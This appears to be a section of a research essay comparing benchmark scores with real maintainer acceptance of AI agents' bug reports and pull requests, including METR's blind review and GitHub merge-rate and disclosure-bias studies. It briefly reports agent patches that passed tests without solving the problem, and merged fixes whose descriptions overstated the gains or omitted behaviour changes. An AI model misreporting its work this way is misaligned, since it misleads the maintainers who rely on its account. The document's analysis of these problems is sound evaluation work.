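curl reopened its HackerOne page in March, but Google closed part of its bounty programme in October. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company no longer accepts vulnerability reports for most of its open-source products, which include the Go programming language. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It promised an update in early 2027. Until then, researchers can use its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code.

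Money is one likely reason for the different outcomes. AI has made reports quick to write, and with a reward of $1,000, even an unchecked report with a 1% chance of success is worth $10 on average. curl had stopped paying rewards before it returned to HackerOne, while Google was still paying them.

But a programme can pay rewards and stay open. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google had begun asking researchers for "concrete proof that a bug exists" and preferred short reports with a way to reproduce the flaw. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported in March that Google's open-source programme would also demand stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, but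 the programme still paused product reports six months later.

The size of the programme may also have mattered. curl's team members have worked on curl for years and can often recognise a bad report quickly. Google's programme covers many projects with different maintainers, and its rules for accepting a report vary by project and type of flaw.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. At curl, 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, so "the vast majority" would also describe the share that were not. Stenberg was pleased with this rate partly because many of the remaining reports identified real bugs. Google gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether it received worse reports or counted ordinary bugs as invalid. By October, Stenberg was also writing about an "avalanche" that his team might not survive, as curl moved most of its reports out of HackerOne.

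### Reports that nobody has fixed

A fix is evidence that a reported flaw is real, because maintainers rarely change code for a flaw that doesn't exist. But maintainers can take months to review a report, and until they do, the lack of a fix doesn't show that the report is bad.

Anthropic (2026) publishes statistics on the flaws that Claude has found in open-source software, along with a ledger of individual findings. Each entry starts as a hash, a code that Anthropic computes from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, but not that the maintainers agreed with it.

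Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers. It had marked 1,654 as duplicates, withdrawn 419 and not yet reported 193.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the 217 fixes a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The other 4,866 reports can include ones that maintainers haven't opened or have agreed to fix, as well as ones they consider wrong. Several of the newest entries dated from 31 October, two days before the count.

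Even the number of fixes depends on the definition of a fix. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's summary gives 629 patched findings, nearly three times the number marked as fixed in the ledger. The larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By that count, maintainers had patched 12.4% of the 5,087 reported findings. They had not responded to 1,452 of them.

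The fix rate also falls whenever Anthropic sends a large batch of new reports, even if maintainers keep working at the same speed. Garrity contrasts 15 new fixes since September with nearly 12,000 new findings, but most of those findings had not reached a maintainer. It would be fairer to take the reports sent in one month and count how many had a fix after, say, six months. The public totals allow only a rough version of this. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6.1%. If all 629 patches by November were for flaws in that group, the share would be 39.4%. The share of the May group patched by November is probably between the two, though Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals.

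A duplicate in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity treats the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws before maintainers could act on Anthropic's reports, but it is weak evidence of that. It does mean that maintainers had received many repeat reports of the same bugs.

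Garrity's criticism of Anthropic's 94.2% true positive rate is better supported. External security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Claude produced 37,966 candidates, so the rate covers only 17% of them. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decline to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without having the firms check them, and warns that these may include false positives. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

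Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, which has reported 120 findings in 15 projects. He says his team checks each finding and adds evidence before sending it to a maintainer, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own product, and the projects may have had more time to respond. But 120 reports across 15 projects are also much easier for maintainers to handle than 45 sent to curl in a single morning.

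### BountyBench

Evaluators can avoid waiting for a verdict by using flaws for which a bounty programme has already paid. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents as attackers and defenders of real software, and values each success at the amount of the original bounty. As with SWE-Lancer, nobody pays for the agents' work.

This replay leaves out several stages that determine whether a live report earns a payout. An agent that rediscovers a $1,000 flaw can be credited with $1,000 in the replay, but a live programme would close the same report as a duplicate and pay nothing. Duplicates made up a fifth of XBOW's reports, so this omission matters a lot to anyone predicting an agent's income. The agent also doesn't have to choose a promising target among thousands, persuade an owner that the flaw matters, or compete with other people who run the same model.

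Bounty prices go out of date. The curl project would now pay nothing for a vulnerability that earned a bounty in 2025, and in 2026 Google raised some rewards for Android flaws and cut some for Chrome flaws. As with freelance jobs, AI could also push down the price of flaws it finds easily, even though an attacker could still do just as much damage with them.

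## Code merged by project maintainers

A maintainer who merges a pull request adds code to the project, whereas a company that accepts a vulnerability report agrees to repair code it already has. Automated tests can show that a change does what they check for, but the maintainer also has to decide whether the project should take responsibility for the new code.

### What maintainers weigh

Much of code review has little to do with whether the code works. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) cites research in which most of the problems reviewers found made code harder to read and change but did not affect what it did. Farrag also examined 92,042 review comments on AI agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% pointed to existing code outside the change. In such comments, a reviewer may tell the contributor to reuse an existing function or follow the conventions of a neighbouring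 file.

A maintainer may also refuse a change because the project doesn't need it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GitHub's Copilot agent found that a program looked up the user's name and email address again for every item in a list. Copilot wrote a new service to store them, changing 188 lines across five files. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system for storing such data.

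Trust also affects whether maintainers accept a change, since nobody can check all its consequences. A 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests by Tsay and colleagues, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that a contributor's earlier dealings with a project raised the odds of acceptance more than including tests did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists reasons maintainers gave for marking contributions as "slop", or careless AI output, including insufficient checking, incorrect fixes, breaches of the project's AI policy and suspected malicious code. Maintainers closed most of these pull requests without comment. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI changes that had passed automated checks than human ones.

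### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published a study that compared maintainers' decisions with automated tests on the same code. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark runs tests to check whether it solves the problem.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, but they may sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognisable patterns and the human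 patches were already part of the projects they maintained.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR asked them to apply their usual standards, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the projects' automated checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the software, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests. This helped the AI patches, because METR had not set the agents up to write tests.

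For the main results, the maintainers reviewed only AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This probably had little effect on the results, because when the maintainers separately checked 31 failing patches for 27 problems, they found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

After an adjustment for how strict the maintainers were, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that reviewer's taste.

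The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality; for example, they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the project or did not solve the problem. These last two reasons are more serious for the benchmark, because the patches had passed its tests even though the code behaved incorrectly.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in accepted patches, though many of its failures now concerned only quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

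METR also estimated how long a task would have to take a person for each model to succeed at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The estimates are rough because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length. Weaker evidence suggests that the models were also improving 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available when they were released.

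None of these merges was real, so the maintainers had no stake in the outcome. The agents also had no chance to revise their work. On GitHub, a request for changes usually comes in the middle of a review, and the contributor then fixes the style or adds what is missing, but METR counted such a request as a rejection. It therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers, and it expects better prompting or feedback to solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

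### The golden baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR calls these "golden patches", and the share accepted is the golden baseline. It divides each model's score by this figure:

adjusted score = raw acceptance rate / golden baseline

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68, or 50%. Every golden patch passes the benchmark's tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

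On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to something they would merge, so the baseline doesn't mean that a third of them were bad. Most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, on which careful maintainers can easily differ, and a project's standards can change over the years.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or about 0.068, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 55% to 81%. Dividing a raw score of 34% by a baseline in that range gives anything from about 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

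The models did worse with maintainers than on the tests, with or without METR's baseline adjustment. The average gap was 24.2 points with the adjustment and 34.9 without it. These figures imply that, before the adjustment, the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The baseline doesn't affect the order of the models, because METR divides all their scores by the same number.

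Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and never accept bad patches. The human patches had an advantage because they were final versions that had already been through a real review. First drafts by the same people would probably have done worse, which would have lowered the baseline and raised the models' adjusted scores.

### Acceptance rates on GitHub

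In real merges, the maintainer has a stake in the outcome and the code can be revised. Most research on these merges uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used a version with 932,791 pull requests from five agents, up to 1 August 2025. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 814,522 of them. The others come from Copilot, Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous software engineer.

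AIDev identifies an agent's work by traces such as the account that opened the pull request or the name of the branch. These traces don't prove that the agent wrote all the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab audited 325 merged pull requests and found that the agent had made every substantive change in 67% of them. In another 22%, a person had made some of the changes, and in 6% a person had made them all. The rest were unclear.

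Acceptance rates also depend on which pull requests the researchers count. All three columns below use projects that at least 100 GitHub users have bookmarked. For the first column, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) divided merged pull requests by all those submitted for each type of task, then averaged the results. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left out pull requests that were still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also required a review or comment from someone other than the author, and a permissive software licence.

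| Author | All submitted, averaged over task types | Closed | Closed, with a review or comment from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 67% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 55% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 45% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| People | — | 82.6% | — |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 38 points in the first column to 10 in the last. The strictest filter keeps 44% of Copilot's pull requests and 9% of Codex's, largely because other people rarely comment on Codex's work. In the unfiltered data, 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments.

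Acceptance also depends heavily on the type of task. Pinna and colleagues found acceptance rates of 84.0% for routine chores, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Users choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices differ between agents. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while more than half of Claude Code's added features. On writing tests, Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex (64.7% against 59.6%), although its overall rate was 16 percentage points lower.

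Comparing agents within one type of task removes part of this problem. Pinna and colleagues did this and found that only 6 of 64 differences between pairs of agents were statistically significant, 5 of them for bug fixes. But one bug fix can be far harder than another, and the agents worked in different projects. The agents' names also refer to products rather than models. Cursor, for example, lets users choose among models from several companies, so its acceptance rate doesn't measure how good any one model is.

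### Authors who merge their own work

Many pull requests from coding agents go to projects that the agent's user runs. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from the user's account, and a user with merge rights can then merge them without asking anyone. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests that tried to make software faster. Of those that were merged, the user had merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, so somebody else has to merge them.

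A merged Codex change therefore often shows only that its user was satisfied. Users can also inspect Codex's work before they open a pull request, and the merge rate leaves out any attempt they discard at that point. Devin's failures are more likely to appear as public pull requests and so be counted.

Users who merge their own agents' work tend to do it quickly. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. The owner of one audio project took four minutes to merge a 19-line change meant to save the results of a calculation for reuse. The code checked for a saved value that it had never stored, so the program still repeated the calculation in the case the change was meant to speed up.

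How often a project had merged earlier pull requests from agents predicted whether it would merge a performance fix much better than the content of the change did. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Qi and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the kind of inefficiency, the presence of tests or an attached measurement. However, merged fixes deleted more old code relative to what they added.

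Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% ended for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already solved the problem, and 33.1% showed no reason. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation in a larger share of their sample, 67.9%, probably in part because they relied on the discussions, while Peralta and colleagues also used test results. Both samples included some pull requests that were only trials of an agent and that nobody intended to merge.

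Devin's acceptance rate is also low because Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. A change that a maintainer was too busy to open therefore counts as a rejection. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity.

Separating clear failures from other rejections can reverse a ranking of coding agents. In the dataset that Peralta and colleagues sampled from, projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. In their sample, clear failures made up 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. If those shares hold throughout the dataset, about 11% of Devin's pull requests were clear failures, compared with about 14% of Codex's. The unexplained rejections could reverse the order again.

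Merged code may also include human help. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had given feedback or added code themselves in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests, and in 59% of those from Copilot. Some successes are therefore the joint work of the agent and the reviewer. METR's study did not include this kind of revision.

### Approval by someone else

Qi and colleagues compared agents and people under the same maintainers by collecting pull requests from five projects over the first half of 2025. Agents submitted 1,059, almost all of them from Devin, and people submitted 953. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of those from people. The table shows where the two groups differed.

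| Step | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved the change | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among approved changes | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among changes without such approval | 12% | 61% |
| Merged, overall | 41% | 80% |

Most of the difference in merge rates comes from changes that nobody else approved. When an unapproved human change was merged, the person who wrote it did the merging 88% of the time, whereas Devin generally couldn't merge its own changes. If unapproved agent changes had been merged at the human rate of 61%, the agents' overall merge rate would have been about 73%. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

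Reviewers' judgement shows in the approval rate, which was lower for the agents even after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the author's standing and the project. The nearly equal merge rates after approval aren't evidence that the agents' code was as good, because approving a change is almost the same decision as merging it, and nearly all approved changes are merged.

Approval also meant different things at different projects. At Airbyte, reviewers approved 72 of 169 agent changes but only 17 of 162 human ones, because people usually merged their own work without waiting for approval. At crewAI, reviewers approved 31 of 283 agent changes and 205 of 284 human ones. Pooling the two would average a project where mostly outsiders need approval with one where colleagues routinely get it.

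Two proposed changes at crewAI show how little the code itself may affect whether a change is merged. Devin proposed deleting two lines that put duplicate text into a model's instructions. An automated review appeared within two minutes, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. An acceptance rate would count the same edit as one failure and one success, whether the difference came from distrust of AI or from a colleague being available.

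### What happens after the merge

Reviewers approve some changes that don't work. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged performance fixes and timed the software before and after each one. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three helped less than the agent had claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen also changed the program's behaviour in ways the description hadn't mentioned. One replaced a slow search with a fast one that missed some of the entries. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to rebuild and test, which favoured small changes with small gains, so the failure rate may be lower in general.

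Faults in merged code can surface once people use it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired merged ones. They treated a bug fix as a candidate if the same project merged it within 30 days and it edited at least one of the same files. The researchers and an AI judge then checked whether each candidate repaired a fault that the earlier change had introduced. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one.

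Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges had a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The absolute difference is small, at a little over one extra fix per 100 merges. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so an evaluator could get a useful signal early.

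Codex had the highest acceptance rate for closed pull requests and the highest rate of follow-up fixes, at 5.5%. Light review may explain both, but people who run an agent in their own project may also notice faults sooner and return to the same files more often. Faults are fixed only if someone finds them, so bad code that nobody runs appears to have no faults by this measure. The study also missed repairs made after 30 days or in other files.

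When merged agent code needed a fix, the same agent wrote it in 69.6% of cases and people wrote it in 27.4%. Follow-up fixes may therefore require little human labour, although someone may still have to report the fault and review the repair.

A revert, which undoes a merged change, is a clearer sign that maintainers regret accepting it. GitClear, a code analysis company, examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. It found that developers reverted or rewrote a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. The data cover all code, so they don't show whether AI wrote those lines.

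Survival studies follow individual lines of code instead. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They compared how quickly agents' lines and human lines in the same projects were altered or deleted. At any given moment, agents' lines were less likely to change (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so they lasted somewhat longer.

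That difference was statistically significant when every pull request had equal weight, but not when every line did. The researchers illustrate why weighting matters with an invented project that merges 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the other 99 adds ten lines that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

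In November, the same team tested how much such choices affect the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Code from agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code more often than chance would explain. The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 versions showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the researchers accounted for how one edit often changes many lines in a project at once.

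Even a firm result on how long merged code lasts would be an ambiguous measure of quality, because developers rewrite good code to add features and leave bad code alone if nobody uses it. The reason for a change is more informative than its timing. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 182 projects by Xia and Miller, who found that agents' code and human code lasted about equally long, but that developers corrected faults in agents' code at 1.49 times the rate for human code. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the reasons for each change.

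Selection affects all of these comparisons. If maintainers approve agents' work more reluctantly, the merged changes will be better than the agents' average and may last longer for that reason. The survival studies also needed at least five months of history after each merge, and the agents' pull requests they followed date from August 2025 or earlier, so their results describe agents that are now more than a year old.

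## Whether disclosing AI authorship changes acceptance

Merge rates reflect maintainers' attitudes to AI as well as code quality if maintainers reject changes from AI agents that they would accept from colleagues. This may have happened at crewAI, where a two-line deletion by the AI agent Devin lapsed without being merged, while a developer's identical deletion was merged in 14 minutes.

An evaluator predicting how many of an agent's changes projects will accept should include the effect of disclosing AI authorship, because it will affect the agent's results in practice, but one comparing the agent's skill with a person's should remove it. Disclosure also complicates comparisons over time, since merge rates could rise as maintainers get used to AI, even if the code is no better.

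### Experiments with identical code

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of disclosure by asking 1,026 engineers to assess the same short piece of Python, described as another engineer's work written either with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly between the two groups, with Dataconomy reporting averages of 7.02 and 6.90. Reviewers may therefore think less of an engineer for using AI without rejecting the code.

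Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves marked the AI user down by 0.46 standard deviations, while adopters marked them down by 0.02, according to Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*.

Butler and colleagues looked for the same penalty at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI. They had 447 of the company's software engineers each review four pieces of code in late 2025. Each piece had a fictional author, either a Level 1 engineer (the most junior grade) or a Principal. The accompanying message ended by saying either that AI had helped to generate the code or that it had not. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so a consistent difference in ratings would have to come from the labels.

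Ratings of the author's competence were 0.034 standard deviations lower with the AI label, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.130 to a gain of 0.061. The interval includes zero and excludes a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found, which would be about 0.28 on this scale. The label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code either. But reviewers rated the same code 0.148 standard deviations higher, and its author's competence 0.178 higher, when they believed the author held the senior rank of Principal.

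The two studies' results are more consistent than they first appear. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the reviewers used AI to write code at least occasionally. If they reacted like the adopters and non-adopters in the earlier study, the average penalty would be 0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46, or about 0.03 standard deviations. That is close to the Microsoft estimate and too small for that study to detect. But adopters may also differ from other engineers in other ways, so this doesn't prove that using AI removes the penalty.

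The effects of the two labels at Microsoft are also hard to compare. The author's job title appeared in a header beside a name and photograph, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the message. After each review, reviewers answered a question about the author's level before giving any ratings, but they were never asked whether the author had used AI. Some reviewers noticed the disclosure, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But nobody knows how many reviewers missed it, and those who did couldn't have reacted to it. The reviewers also worked for a company that sells AI coding tools, and they never had to accept or reject the code.

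Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision labelled as human or AI. Some of the revisions were wrong. The label had no statistically supported effect, but reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a present-day maintainer's decision to merge, although a small revision carries less risk than a whole pull request.

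Two earlier projects did find a penalty. In one, a 2020 brain-imaging study, Huang and colleagues had 37 students review changes supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted changes attributed to the machine less often, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the association as small. The supposed machine author was an automatic repair tool that predated today's models and worked without human help, whereas participants in the Microsoft study were judging a person who had used AI as an aid.

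Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. As Butler and colleagues summarise them, evaluators had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading. The drop in trust was smaller among evaluators who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear. Although these experiments measured trust in a person and not acceptance of code, they are a reason to doubt that familiarity with AI will remove the effect everywhere.

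An AI label can also change how people review code without changing their verdict. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. The researchers adapted the code from human-written projects and labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

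Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, spending about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on one 25-line passage. But the length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone is reading, stayed the same. Distrust may not explain all of the extra time, because each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code.

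Twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, and those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. The same label can therefore make one reviewer stricter about a fault that another stops looking for, so it can affect individual reviewers even when its average effect is near zero.

### Disclosed and silent agents on GitHub

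The experiments used mock reviews. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied the outcomes of 349,156 real pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026 in 49,241 GitHub repositories. All of them changed infrastructure code, which describes servers, networks and access permissions so that software can set them up automatically.

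The researchers classed an agent as disclosed if its own account opened the pull request or the request carried its signature. They classed it as silent if its only traces were in the commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. The table leaves out 111,192 pull requests from simpler bots, which mostly update software components.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
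|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | — |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the month and the infrastructure tool. Projects merged silent agents' work more often than people's overall, but less often within the same repository, because silent agents tend to work in repositories that merge most of what they receive. Repositories with silent-agent work merged 86.2% of people's pull requests, compared with 75.6% in other repositories.

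An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen:

| Author | Project A | Project B | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 of 100 merged (95%) | 60 of 100 merged (60%) | 155 of 200 merged (77.5%) |
| Silent agents | 72 of 80 merged (90%) | 11 of 20 merged (55%) | 83 of 100 merged (83%) |

The agents' acceptance rate is 5 points lower than people's in each project but 5.5 points higher overall, because the agents send 80% of their work to the project that accepts nearly everything. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An evaluator who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that maintainers prefer the agents' work.

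Barrak and colleagues then tested whether the type of change could explain why disclosed agents do worse. They removed copied and demonstration repositories and capped the number of pull requests from each repository. Two language models sorted the changes into types, such as creating new infrastructure or fixing a fault, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

In this smaller set, disclosed agents' pull requests were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge than people's in the same repository, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 12.3. Silent agents' pull requests were 2.1 points less likely to merge than people's. Comparing only changes of the same type did not alter either gap. The disclosed agents trailed people by 6 to 12 points on almost every type. The silent agents roughly matched people on most types but fell 11.6 points behind on upgrades to newer versions of components. Many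 of the refused upgrades may have been closed for reasons other than quality. Of ten that the researchers read from silent agents, automatic clean-up had closed four and newer updates had replaced three.

### Two readings of the 8.4 points

Maintainers may judge work more harshly when it is labeled as AI-written. Disclosed agents do worse than silent ones by 6.3 points (8.4 − 2.1), although both kinds of work come from AI. There is also no clear evidence that agents write worse infrastructure code. Barrak and colleagues compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human changes, looking for patterns that may waste computing resources. Agents introduced at least one such pattern in 10.4% of the pairs, and people did in 10.3%. In the 351 pairs with disclosed agents, the figures were 15.1% for agents and 13.1% for people, but that is too few pairs to establish a difference.

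Reviewers also say they treat AI work differently. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the difference in respondents' willingness to accept AI and human changes was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Even when the refactor had passed automated checks, 146 respondents were less willing to accept it without further explanation if it came from AI rather than a person, and 21 were more willing. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked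 specifically about extra explanation from a person.

These answers don't establish bias. People asked about AI pull requests in general may think of the average one, and the average may really be worse. Most respondents to Rahman, Alam and colleagues' survey had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests. Of the 158 who explained why AI changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.7% a lack of someone accountable. The share who would pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code rose from 14.6% for human changes to 29.3% for AI ones. Reviewers can learn from the label that nobody understands a change well enough to maintain it, and that problem would remain if the label were removed.

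The other possible explanation is that disclosed and undisclosed agents work under different conditions. Developers who submit an agent's commits themselves can screen them first, as Codex's users do. If the agent opens the pull request itself, the maintainer may be the first person to look at the code. Copilot's work had a merge rate of 86.6% when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when Copilot did.

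Claude's work, by contrast, merged at almost the same rate whether its authorship was undisclosed or disclosed (88.3% and 89.8%). Claude Code usually works through its user's account even when it signs the pull request, so its disclosed work is still usually linked to a person. This suggests that acceptance depends more on whose account submits the work than on whether the AI signs it. The evidence is weak, though, because these rates don't adjust for differences between repositories.

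The account submitting a change also affects who can merge it, which explained most of the gap between agents and people in Qi and colleagues' five projects. Follow-up also matters because a developer can answer questions or revise a neglected change. Among the disclosed agents' unmerged pull requests, 75.4% had no clear reason for closing, and maintainers had explicitly rejected only about 6.4%. Barrak and colleagues also closely read 60 refused agent changes, half of them from disclosed agents. Four closures explicitly objected to AI-generated work, and all four involved disclosed agents.

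*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the dominant factor in merge outcomes for both people and agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors who owned none of a project's code had a merge rate of 84.8% for work done with AI and 78.4% for work done without it. Among the leading code owners, AI-assisted work had the lower rate, at 73.2% against 89.7%. A uniform bias against AI would have lowered both groups' rates, so these figures are evidence against a simple account of bias. They don't measure the size of any bias, because they don't hold the work constant either.

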